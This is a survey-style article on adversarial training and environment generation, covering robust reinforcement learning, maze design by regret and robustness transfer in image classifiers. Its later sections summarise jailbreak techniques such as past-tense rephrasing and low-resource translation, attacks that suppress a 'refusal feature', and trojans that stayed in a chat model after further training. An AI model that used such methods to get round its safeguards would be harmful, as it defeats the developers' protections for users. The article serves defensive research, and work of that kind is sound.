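# Adversarial environment generation and overfitting to the adversary

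## What it means to train an agent against an adversary

Adversarial environment generation trains and tests artificial agents under conditions chosen by a second party, the adversary. The adversary is rewarded when the agent does badly, so it looks for conditions the agent handles poorly, and the agent then practises on them. Researchers have used versions of the method on simulated robots, maze-solving programs, game players and language models. They want the agent to be robust, meaning that it keeps performing well when conditions differ from those of ordinary training. But an agent that does well against one adversary may have learned only what that adversary tends to do, rather than how to deal with hard conditions. Researchers call this overfitting to the adversary.

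### The agent, the adversary and the loop between them

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Its return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less:

J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

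Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over any randomness in the run.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that we will use throughout. A robot is learning to walk east while a wind blows across its path from the north or the south. The robot earns reward for walking. The adversary controls the wind, up to some maximum force, and its reward at every step is the negative of the robot's. This makes the contest a zero-sum game, because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

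Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start both sides from random policies. They hold the wind's policy fixed while the robot trains against it for a number of rounds, then freeze the robot's policy while the wind learns to topple it. They repeat these two phases until neither side changes much. This is co-training, in which each side adapts as the other changes. Both sides can also learn at the same time. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, updates them concurrently in a board game where an attacker designs enemy units and a team of four defenders tries to survive them.

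The loop gives the robot an adversarial curriculum, a series of lessons that changes as the robot improves. Once the robot can brace against a steady north wind, that wind earns the adversary little reward, so the adversary has an incentive to try a south wind or gusts. Whether and how far the adversary changes the wind depends on how well it learns.

### Levels and the worst case

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes an environment with free parameters that an adversary can set. Filling them in produces a concrete environment, called a level. In a maze, the free parameters might be the positions of the walls, which the adversary sets before the agent starts. They can also change from step to step, as in the paper's example of a simulated robot with extra forces acting on it at each moment. In the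 wind example, a level is therefore a whole sequence of winds, such as calm for ten steps and then a strong wind from the south. If the adversary watches the robot and reacts, as it does in the work of Pinto and colleagues, the setting is a rule that turns the adversary's observations into a force.

The perturbation space is the set of all levels the adversary may choose. The designer fixes it in advance, for instance by capping the force of the wind. An agent's worst-case performance is its return on the level in that space where it does worst, and the basic objective of adversarial training is to make this number as high as possible:

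max over π of [ min over θ ∈ Θ of J(π, θ) ]

The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, θ for a level, Θ for the perturbation space, and J(π, θ) for the return π earns on θ. The inner part of the objective finds the worst level for a given policy, and the outer part picks the policy with the highest return on its worst level. Suppose one gait earns 100 points in calm air and 10 in the worst permitted wind, while a more cautious gait earns 70 and 40. The objective, which game theorists call maximin, favours the cautious gait. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes it as a game in which the agent commits to a policy before the run starts and the adversary chooses the environment. A policy that solves the problem is guaranteed to earn at least the maximin value on every level in Θ.

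Domain randomisation is the obvious alternative. Here nobody searches for the agent's weaknesses. The designer draws levels at random from a fixed distribution and trains the agent to do well on average:

max over π of [ average over θ drawn from p of J(π, θ) ]

where p is the distribution the designer chose. In robotics this usually means varying friction, mass or sensor noise, often uniformly within a range, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. The average can hide a great deal. If a long, strong side wind comes up in one draw out of a thousand, a robot that always falls in it loses almost nothing by the measure of domain randomisation, and it gets very little practice at standing up. An adversary would produce that wind again and again for as long as the robot kept falling.

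The inner minimum of the maximin objective can be extremely hard to compute, because it means finding the worst level. Grand-Clément shows, with a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that even for one fixed policy, deciding whether the worst-case return falls below a given threshold can be NP-hard. No efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems. The problem is easier if the adversary can set the behaviour of each state of the environment independently, but many realistic perturbation spaces don't allow this. For example, a single friction coefficient affects the robot wherever it steps.

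In practice, then, researchers replace the exact minimum with a learned adversary. Schott and colleagues write this version as a pair of linked problems: the attacker optimises its own objective given the agent, and the agent maximises its return against the attacker that results. The substitution has a consequence that is easy to miss. If the learned adversary settles on some level θ′ in Θ, then

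J(π, θ′) ≥ min over θ ∈ Θ of J(π, θ)

since the minimum is by definition no higher than the return on any one level. The return an agent earns against its training adversary is thus an upper limit on its worst-case performance. The true figure may lie just below it or very far below it, and the training run by itself does not reveal which. Overfitting to the adversary can hide in that gap.

### Where the idea comes from

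Engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. They design a controller for an aircraft or a chemical plant using a mathematical model of the system, and the model is never exactly right. In robust control, which took shape from the late 1970s, engineers assume the error lies within stated bounds and look for a controller that performs acceptably for every error within them. H-infinity control, the best-known branch, limits how strongly disturbances can affect the system. The maximin rule is older. Dennis and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed it for decisions under ignorance.

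A parallel line of research grew out of operations research. A Markov decision process models step-by-step decisions in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. The robust version, which Grand-Clément dates to 1973 and which became an active field in the mid-2000s, does not assume that these probabilities are known exactly. The analyst collects all the values of the probabilities that fit the available data into an uncertainty set, the counterpart of Θ, and imagines an opponent, sometimes called Nature, who picks the least favourable.

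Pinto and colleagues brought the two lines of work into deep reinforcement learning in 2017. They borrowed from robust control the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. High friction, for instance, acts like a force at the points of contact that opposes motion. A robot that has learned to walk on carpet in simulation may later have to walk on ice, and nobody can list every such difference beforehand. So they trained an adversary to apply forces at chosen points, such as both feet of a two-legged walker. They framed their aim in terms of conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average performance over the worst x% of cases. In their version, the adversary's strength takes the place of the percentage, and a stronger adversary shifts the training towards worse cases.

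From 2020 the adversary began to design whole environments. Dennis and colleagues named the general problem unsupervised environment design. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, explain it with a grid world in which a second learning agent places walls between the first agent and its goal. If the second agent were rewarded only for the first agent's failure, it could seal off the goal, so they reward it for regret instead, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the first agent's own. The motive is still much the same in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which presents generating many environments automatically as a remedy for agents that have seen too little variety. For example, a driving agent that has only seen mountains may fail badly on flat ground. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, extends the search for weaknesses to opponents in two-player games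 and to prompts for language models.

### Overfitting inside and outside the perturbation space

An agent has overfitted to its adversary if it does well against the adversary it faced in training but badly against others. Here "badly" means worse than some other agent could do under the same conditions, so a robot's failure in a gale that no robot could withstand is not evidence of overfitting. This definition covers two different problems.

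An agent may fail against other adversaries with the same powers as the one it trained against. If the training adversary has settled on wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north at every step and walks well. When a south wind of the same strength blows, that lean helps to knock the robot over, even though the south wind was always in the perturbation space. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that if the adversary always responds to a given state with the same push, the agent can rely on never meeting the opposite push there, although the rules allow it. This is overfitting inside the perturbation space, and it means that training has fallen short of its own objective, because a true maximin policy would have protected the robot against both winds.

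An agent may also fail under disturbances that its adversary could never have produced. In the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues, the adversary adds a limited push to the robot's own actions, and such pushes cannot imitate large changes in the mass of the body or the friction of its joints. Overfitting outside the perturbation space is harder to attribute to the training algorithm, because even an agent that solves the maximin problem perfectly has no guaranteed performance on levels outside Θ. If there is a remedy, it is to change what the adversary can control. Pinto and colleagues hoped that forces could substitute for many other differences between simulation and reality, but how far they do so has to be tested experimentally.

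Both failures differ from ordinary overfitting to training levels, which can happen without an adversary. An agent trained in only one or a few environments learns their peculiarities, which *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls inevitable when the training environment is fixed or limited. For example, a robot that has walked on only one track may have memorised its bumps. The usual remedy is to train on more tracks, but this can fail against an adversary, which may supply a million different levels that all share its bias. The pattern of gusts might differ in every level, for instance, while the wind always blows from the north. The agent then handles new levels from this adversary but fails on levels from another source.

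### General skill or the habits of one opponent

Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes to expect, and Hill is optimistic. In his game, the attacker builds units from a large menu of traits such as speed, health and range, and adjusts its choices to the defenders' current weaknesses. He argues that the defenders therefore cannot rely on memorised solutions to a fixed set of problems and must learn a more general and adaptive policy. If they lose an old skill, the attacker can return to the strategy that skill countered. Pinto and colleagues similarly hoped that a policy robust to all disturbances would also be robust to the differences between training and test.

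Grand-Clément gives some theoretical support for this with a small example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth a point and the other to a state worth nothing, and the adversary fixes which is which before the start. In the worst case, an agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time. An agent with memory tosses the coin once, observes where it ends up, and takes the right action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, Grand-Clément's formulas give a worst-case return of about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it, out of a possible 4.7. The best policy against this adversary is therefore the one that finds out which action is good. But the result assumes that either action could be the good one. If the training adversary always made the same action the good one, the agent would earn the full 4.7 by repeating it and would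 have no reason to observe where it ends up.

In the pessimistic case, an agent learns only what it needs to handle its opponent, so if the opponent has habits, the agent learns to handle those habits. Pinto and colleagues saw this danger in a fixed adversary, so they let theirs keep learning. Adversaries that learn also raise doubts. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) questions self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, which makes it robust against itself but not necessarily against other opponents. In work on automated driving, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) lists overfitting to a specific adversary among the core challenges of the field.

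The return during training doesn't show which of the two views is right. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high return against an adversary may only mean that the adversary is weak, and a low one may only mean that the agent is weak. A more informative test is to freeze the agent and run it against wind policies from other training runs, with the same cap on force. If the robot has general skill, its return should be about as high against these policies as against the one it trained with, but it should drop sharply if the robot has learned the habits of its training adversary. Testing the robot without wind also helps, since a robot that has learned to lean may keep leaning in still air.

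A good result against borrowed adversaries is weaker evidence than a bad one, because they learned to topple other robots and may be poor at toppling this one. A harder test is to train a new adversary from scratch against the frozen robot alone. Ice and heavy loads test the claim outside the perturbation space, where the results may differ. A robot could withstand every permitted wind and still fail on ice, which would support the optimists only for the disturbances the designer included. Hill's own comparisons use opponents that act at random. They can show that co-training changes how both sides play, but they don't test his claim about general skill, which would require attackers from outside the training run.

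## Deciding what the adversary may change

A worst-case guarantee covers only the perturbation space Θ, so designers decide much of what the agent can become robust to before training starts, when they choose what the adversary may change. If they allow too little, such as only pushes through a robot's motors, training does not address other failures.

### Too narrow or too wide

One response is to let the adversary change more. Adding a level to Θ can only lower a policy's worst case or leave it unchanged, since the minimum over a larger set is never higher. A lower worst case is acceptable if the agent might really meet the new level and some policy can handle it. Adding other levels makes the maximin objective less useful. In the earlier example, the cautious gait earned 40 points in the worst permitted wind and the other gait earned 10. If the designer also permits a hurricane in which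 both gaits earn nothing, each gait's worst case is zero, and the maximin objective no longer gives any reason to prefer the cautious one. The same thing happens in a maze if the adversary may wall off the goal, because an agent that searches well and an agent that stands still both score zero.

Levels can also be possible but unrealistic. A robot might learn to survive a wind that reverses direction ten times a second by crouching and creeping, and then do the same in ordinary weather. The space of levels can also be large in ways that don't matter for the task. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, give the example of a robot arm that learns to pick up objects. An adversary that can repaint the objects any colour has an enormous space to search, but training against it makes the arm robust to colour without making it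 any better at picking up awkward shapes.

### A learned space of realistic environments

Ren and Majumdar's method, DRAGEN, is meant for environments that a short list of parameters can't describe, such as photographs or three-dimensional objects. Letting an adversary alter every pixel or every point on a surface would mostly produce noise. DRAGEN therefore learns realistic variation from examples and restricts the adversary to it.

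One approach is to fit an autoencoder to a training set of environments. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each environment E into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder rebuilds an environment from such a list. The space of these lists is called the latent space. Small changes to z tend to produce plausible variants of E, such as a mug with a narrower opening.

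Next they limit how far the adversary may go. The training set corresponds to a cloud of points in the latent space, a distribution P₀. The adversary may replace it with any distribution P within a Wasserstein distance ρ of P₀, and the agent minimises its expected cost C against the worst of these:

min over π of [ max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E[ C(π, E) ] ], with E drawn from P

The Wasserstein distance W is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the share of probability moved times the distance it moves. Ren and Majumdar illustrate it with three sets of objects whose lengths are spread evenly over 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 metres. The first set is at distance 1 from the second and 2 from the third, which matches intuition. Many other measures of difference ignore how far apart the lengths are.

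Distance in the latent space should also reflect what matters for the task, or the adversary may use up its allowed distance on changes in colour. Ren and Majumdar therefore train a third network, jointly with the autoencoder, to predict from z how badly the current policy will do. They also limit how fast this prediction can change with z, so two environments must lie far apart if the policy is predicted to do much worse in one than in the other.

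The search itself starts from the latent code z₀ of an existing environment and climbs the gradient of

predicted cost of z − λ · ‖z − z₀‖

where λ is a penalty on distance that takes the place of the fixed radius ρ. The climb uses the predicted cost because the simulator gives no gradients. It stops when the predicted cost has risen by a set amount, 20% of the range found across the training set. The decoder turns the result into a new environment, which joins the training set, and the agent trains on the enlarged set. Ren and Majumdar then refit the autoencoder and the cost predictor and start again, for 30 rounds in all.

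Each round starts from a set that already contains environments the adversary generated earlier, so 30 small steps can lead far from the original data. DRAGEN keeps each step small, but it does not train against one fixed Θ, and its theoretical bound applies to predicted cost rather than real cost, so the case for it rests on experiments.

In one experiment, a pendulum carries a camera and must swing itself upright using the camera's view of a backdrop. Scores run from 0 for a pendulum that never moves to 1 for a policy trained with exact knowledge of the pendulum's position. Ren and Majumdar trained policies on backdrops with a landmark of normal size and position, then tested them with the landmark moved or resized. With the landmark closer to the centre, DRAGEN scored 0.43, compared with 0.36 for training without added backdrops. With a smaller landmark, the scores were 0.76 and 0.71.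 On the original backdrops, DRAGEN was slightly worse, at 0.86 against 0.89.

A variant with handwritten digits as backdrops separates the adversary's contribution from the autoencoder's. For the digit 6, DRAGEN scored 0.84 on a second collection of handwriting. When Ren and Majumdar removed the cost predictor and moved the latent codes at random, the score fell to 0.76, about the same as with ordinary image noise. Most of the gain here therefore came from searching for variations with a high predicted cost, rather than from plausible variation alone. For the digit 3, however, one kind of noise did as well as DRAGEN.

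In the grasping experiment, unrealistic shapes lowered the training reward but still improved grasping of new objects, though by less than DRAGEN's realistic shapes did. Domain randomisation, which here glued simple shapes together at random, gave a training reward of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for the original objects alone and 0.91 for DRAGEN. On a real arm with 40 household objects, the three DRAGEN policies succeeded 95–97.5% of the time, the three trained with domain randomisation 90%, and the three trained on the original objects 82.5–85%.

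All these test results are averages over new environments, not worst cases. Because the autoencoder learns variation from the training set, the adversary probably can't generate kinds of objects that are missing from that set.

### Transfer from one kind of change to another

The choice of perturbation space would matter less if robustness in one space carried over to others. Image classifiers are convenient for measuring whether it does, because a researcher can attack the same trained classifier in many ways. The classifier is the agent, an altered image is a level, and the perturbation space is usually defined by a limit on how much the pixels may change. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, so the adversary can alter a few pixels heavily. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of squared changes.

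Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One trained against ℓ∞ changes classified 92% of unaltered images correctly and 71.0% under the attack it had trained on, but only 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. When the adversary could choose for each image between ℓ∞ noise and a small rotation or shift, its accuracy was 8.7%. A classifier trained on ℓ1 attacks transferred much better, scoring 66.2% against them and 53.4% against ℓ∞ attacks. A classifier trained on rotations and shifts scored zero against ℓ∞ noise.

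Some researchers had called such results overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh think this is a little unfair, since a classifier that resists ℓ∞ changes has done exactly what it was trained to do. They also prove that in some settings, making a classifier more robust to one kind of change necessarily makes it less robust to another.

Their proof uses an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and a great many weak features, each leaning only slightly towards it. An ℓ∞ adversary can nudge every weak feature a little and so make them all point to the wrong class, but it cannot reverse the strong one. An ℓ1 adversary can spend its whole allowance on reversing the strong feature. Now consider an input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1. It could be a +1 that the first adversary has altered or a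 −1 that the second has altered, and nothing in the input reveals which. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such an input, and b the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse kind. Then

accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack = ½ (1 + a − b)
accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = ½ (1 + b − a)

The two always add up to 1, so on average no classifier beats a coin toss. The conflict is milder for real photographs, which are far richer than this task. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier on whichever attack was stronger for each image, and it scored 61.1% when the adversary could choose between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, compared with at most 66.2% if there had been no conflict. In most of their experiments, covering several kinds of attack added 5 to 10 percentage points of error.

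A list of two kinds of change also doesn't cover mixtures of them. A classifier trained on both ℓ∞ noise and rotations scored 65.7% when the adversary had to pick one, and 56.0% when it could combine a weaker version of each. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the scores in the same comparison were 83.8% and 62.6%.

Robustness can also appear to transfer when it hasn't. A digit classifier trained on ℓ∞ changes scored 78.1% against an ℓ2 attack that follows the classifier's gradients, but 14.0% against one that uses only its predictions. Training had flattened the gradients that the first attack needs.

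How hard one trains within a space matters as well as which space it is. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs and tested them on attacks that included adversarially chosen fog, snow, warping and compression. They score a classifier on each attack relative to the best accuracy that training on that very attack can reach, so a score near 100 means that it does about as well as a specialist. For classifiers trained on ℓ∞ changes they found:

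| Largest change per pixel in training (scale 0–255) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score on the training attack | Mean score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rise up to a change of 4. From 8 to 16, the score on the training attack keeps rising while the score on the held-out attacks falls. A developer who tested only with the training attack would choose 16 and get a classifier that handles unfamiliar attacks worse than the one trained at 4. Still, every adversarially trained classifier in the table beats the one with no adversarial training, so even narrow training provided some general robustness.

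Replacing the adversary's set of allowed changes helped more than enlarging it. Training on ℓ2 changes raised the held-out score to 50.7, and fog was the only attack against which it helped little. Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together reached 50.9 but took twice the computing power. A method with no adversary, which mixes simple random alterations of the training images, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images.

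These experiments are several years old, and later training methods have raised scores on unfamiliar attacks. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks remained in 2022 and has since appeared in language models.

### When robustness should carry over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), ask when a developer can expect transfer. The source, S, is the space used in training, and the target, T, is the larger space that the real adversary uses. Since T contains S, the worst-case loss on T is at least as high as on S, and they look for a limit on the difference.

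They split a classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final stage that turns those numbers into a class. The variation of h over a perturbation space N is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of the same image, averaged over images:

V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

If no permitted change moves the features much, no permitted change can alter the answer much. The bound puts this into numbers:

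loss on T − loss on S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ limits how sharply the final stage's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how sharply the loss can change with that output. The bound assumes that both limits exist.

The right-hand side still contains T, which the developer does not know. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that, for every feature extractor under consideration, variation on the target is at most some function s of variation on the source. This function, which they call an expansion function, shrinks to zero as its input does. If such a function exists, the developer can tighten the bound on an unknown target by reducing V(h, S), which is measurable.

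This depends on whether s exists. Dai and colleagues prove that it does for linear feature extractors, under a condition on their weights, when both spaces are ℓp limits, such as ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. In general, s does not exist when the source allows no change, because every h then has zero variation on S, however much it varies on the target. Other pairs are ruled out for the same reason. A feature extractor could ignore brightness completely and still react strongly to rotation, so low variation under changes of brightness does not limit variation under rotation.

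To test the relation on real networks, Dai and colleagues computed both variations for 315 saved versions of their networks per source. In each of four pairings of spaces, a straight line through zero lay above all the points. Its slope ranged from 1.00 to 16.12 and was steepest for a source of ℓ2 changes and a target that added ℓ∞ changes. These measurements cover only some trained networks, whereas the theorem needs the relation to hold for every network in the class. A slope of 16 also gives a weak guarantee, and Dai and colleagues concede that their bounds can be loose.

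Adding a penalty on source variation to ordinary adversarial training, as the bound suggests, works to some degree. A CIFAR10 classifier trained on ℓ∞ changes had 2.5% accuracy when the adversary could choose among stronger ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, warping and recolouring. The penalty raised this to 12.6%, which still leaves about seven images in eight misclassified. Accuracy under the training attack hardly changed, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

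### Perturbing the inside of the network

Another way to cover attacks that nobody has listed is to stop altering the input. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, its activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, let the adversary add a limited disturbance δ to the activations of one hidden layer:

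min over the network's weights of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( g( f(x) + δ ), y ) ]

The function f is the part of the network before the chosen layer, g is the part after it, x is the input, and y is the correct output. The reasoning is that later layers represent inputs using more abstract concepts. Many different inputs may cause a failure through the same internal state, and an adversary that can set this state directly does not have to find any of those inputs.

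Letting the adversary disturb internal activations again gives it too wide a range of changes, because some internal states correspond to no real input. The network may then learn to handle conditions that can never arise. Casper and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping each disturbed activation within the range that occurs naturally in the same batch of data.

They compared the method with adversarial training on inputs, or for text on word embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words), and with random disturbances of the hidden layer. They also planted trojans in each network beforehand. These are hidden behaviours, trained in by a developer or an intruder, that a particular trigger sets off. The later training never included the triggers, so the trojans served as a second kind of unforeseen failure.

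Casper and colleagues tested on ImageNet with 18 held-out attacks from a later version of the suite that Kang and colleagues began. At every level of accuracy on ordinary images, latent training produced the most robust network. They summarise the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by the area under the curve of best compromises. By this measure, latent training improved robustness to the new attacks 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was the same for trojans triggered by an artificial patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature. It was about 1% for a text classifier that had to recognise descriptions of people being injured.

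Some training made the networks worse. Ordinary adversarial training on pixel changes left most saved versions of the image network less robust to the 18 held-out attacks than before training. Some runs did improve, so this doesn't contradict the table above, but a developer can't assume even a small benefit. In experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model, further training on clean text sometimes entrenched the trojans. This happened with adversarial training on word embeddings, latent training and random disturbances, depending on the settings and when training stopped. Which method removed trojans better also depended on the data. Latent training did better with one set of conversations and worse with another, although the trojans were identical.

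Casper and colleagues describe latent adversarial training as less predictable and harder to set up than ordinary adversarial training. Results depend on which layer the adversary disturbs, and the size of a disturbance has no clear meaning, unlike a limit on pixel values. They tried several layers and looked for one that gave high clean and robust accuracy. A developer with no examples of the eventual failure has less to guide that choice. Casper and colleagues did not test against jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

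Later work applies the idea to jailbreaks and restricts which internal changes the adversary may make. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* reports that different attacks work by suppressing the same direction in the model's activations, the refusal feature. Its training method therefore removes that feature and teaches the model to refuse without it. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates a jailbroken model's activations without using knowledge of any attack strategy. Both methods defend against a new attack only if it produces activations like those in training.

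### Covering the requests people might write

Adversarial training of language models often starts from a fixed list of harmful requests and perturbs each one. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this leaves out most of what people might write. They point to earlier studies in which safety-trained models refused a request but complied when somebody rephrased it in the past tense or translated it into a language with little training data. Such requests are ordinary language, and no adversary has to optimise them against a particular model.

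In their account, a perturbation space for language consists of a collection of prompts and the neighbourhood around each one, which the adversary searches by perturbing the prompt's embeddings. Existing methods search these neighbourhoods intensively but start from a small collection of prompts.

Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training, enlarges the collection with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt, but a diffusion model learns prompts and answers jointly, so it can also produce prompts that would plausibly lead to a given answer. They start from a benchmark of harmful behaviours, generate 1,000 candidate prompts for each, and keep the 16 that work best against the model they want to protect, which gives 1,600 prompts in all. They then train the model to refuse these prompts while an adversary disturbs the embeddings.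 A further term in the training objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless conversations close to the original.

The tests used 100 behaviours from a different benchmark. The table gives results for Llama3-8B. Attack success rate here means the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt produced a harmful answer.

| Training | Optimised text (%) | Random variations (%) | Diffusion-generated prompts (%) | Any attack (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
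|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Disturbed embeddings only | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Attack prompts and disturbed embeddings | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Generated prompts and disturbed embeddings | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

The last two rows support the idea of two parts. Training on generated prompts without disturbed embeddings left the model vulnerable to random variations, and training on disturbed embeddings alone left it vulnerable to generated prompts. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the full method reduced the rate at which any attack succeeded to 18%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. With compliance on harmless requests held equal, training on the 16 least effective candidates per behaviour blocked 39% of attacks with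 generated prompts, while training on the 16 most effective blocked 78%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour blocked 46%.

The improvement is narrower than the column for any attack suggests. Against optimised text and random variations, the new method does no better than perturbing embeddings alone. Almost all the gain comes from prompts that a diffusion model wrote, and a diffusion model also wrote the training prompts. The test therefore used new behaviours with a familiar source of prompts, which makes it weak evidence about a held-out adversary. Hu and colleagues did not test the past-tense and translated requests that motivate their work, so it is unclear whether the method fixes those failures.

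They also prove that the average loss on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the average loss on real ones, if the loss never exceeds M in size and the generator's prompts for a given harmful answer differ from real ones by at most ε on average (in total variation, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The bound is informative only if ε is small, which is hard to check because the true distribution of human prompts is unknown. The bound also applies only to the average over what people naturally write, and an attacker can choose a phrasing so rare that it barely affects that average.

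Letting the adversary change more also has a drawback here, though a different one than in the image experiments. A language model that refuses everything is safe against every prompt, whereas a classifier that ignores its input gets most images wrong. Training can therefore make a language model more robust but less useful. The full method cut the share of harmless requests that Llama3-8B answered from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same share as with disturbing embeddings alone. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share fell from 74.8% to 46.4%.

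### Recombining known attacks

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) start from published attacks. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks are mostly old techniques in new combinations. If so, a developer can collect those techniques and train on many combinations of them instead of trying to foresee each attack.

They used an automated pipeline to extract techniques, which they call adversarial skills, from 32 papers on attacks published over two years. They then compressed these skills into a sparse dictionary, a set of basic elements chosen so that combining just a few of them can approximate each skill. A language model wrote a readable description of every element. To test the hypothesis, they checked how well a few elements from earlier attacks could account for attacks not used to build the dictionary. Earlier skills explained the unseen attacks well, and did so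 better as the dictionary covered more skills.

Their training method builds prompts by combining the elements in varied ways, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses the attacks as published. This addresses a weakness that Tramèr and Boneh found in image classifiers, where training on two kinds of change did not protect against mixtures of them. Dabas and colleagues report that their method makes models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and that the models refuse few harmless requests. Covering more skills helped more than adding data, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that a few effective prompts outperform many ineffective ones.

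The hypothesis is easier to confirm on published attacks than on attacks in general. Researchers build on one another's work, so later papers would reuse earlier techniques even if very different ones were possible. A determined attacker has no reason to stay within that literature. Even if an attack can be described in terms of old skills, a model trained on those skills isn't guaranteed to resist it, so the tests on unseen attacks are stronger evidence than the dictionary. An attack that depends on a skill found in none of the 32 papers would lie outside the perturbation space, however many combinations the training had covered.

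## Choosing what the adversary is rewarded for

The perturbation space fixes which levels an adversary may choose, and the adversary's reward determines which of them it looks for. The reward matters a great deal in mazes because one extra wall can make a useful maze impossible to solve. A designer therefore can't easily exclude impossible mazes beforehand, and a badly chosen reward leads the adversary to seek them out.

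Suppose the space contains just three mazes. The agent scores up to 1 for reaching the goal, and more for reaching it quickly.

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible (goal walled off) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The agent averages 0.3 on the hard maze because it finds the goal in only one run out of three.

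### Random levels, failure and regret

Domain randomisation amounts to giving the adversary the same reward for every level, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out. Each of the three mazes would then come up a third of the time, and only the hard one would teach the agent much. In realistic spaces, instructive levels are far rarer. Jaques and Dennis show an agent trained on randomly scattered blocks failing to find the goal in a grid of four walled rooms. Random placement almost never produces such walls, so the agent hadn't learned to walk around them.

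A minimax adversary earns the negative of the agent's return, like the wind in the earlier example. The three mazes are worth 0, −0.95 and −0.3 to it, so it picks the impossible one. The agent scores 0 there whatever it does, so it learns nothing and the adversary keeps choosing the same maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a minimax adversary picks impossible mazes for a simulated mouse searching for cheese. The adversary sampled and edited mazes and kept those with the lowest returns. In most runs, the mouse had no route to the cheese in about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ones. The resulting agents couldn't handle even ordinary mazes.

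An adversary that is rewarded with the agent's regret gets 0, 0.05 and 0.6 for the three mazes and picks the hard one. If practice raises the agent's return there to 0.88, the regret falls to 0.02, and the easy maze becomes more rewarding. Regret also orders the levels sensibly, because the adversary looks for the easiest level that the agent still fails. A beginner that scores 0 everywhere has regrets of 0, 1 and 0.9, so the adversary starts with the easy maze. Jaques and Dennis explain that this happens whenever faster completion earns more, because failing at an easy task then loses more reward than failing at a hard one.

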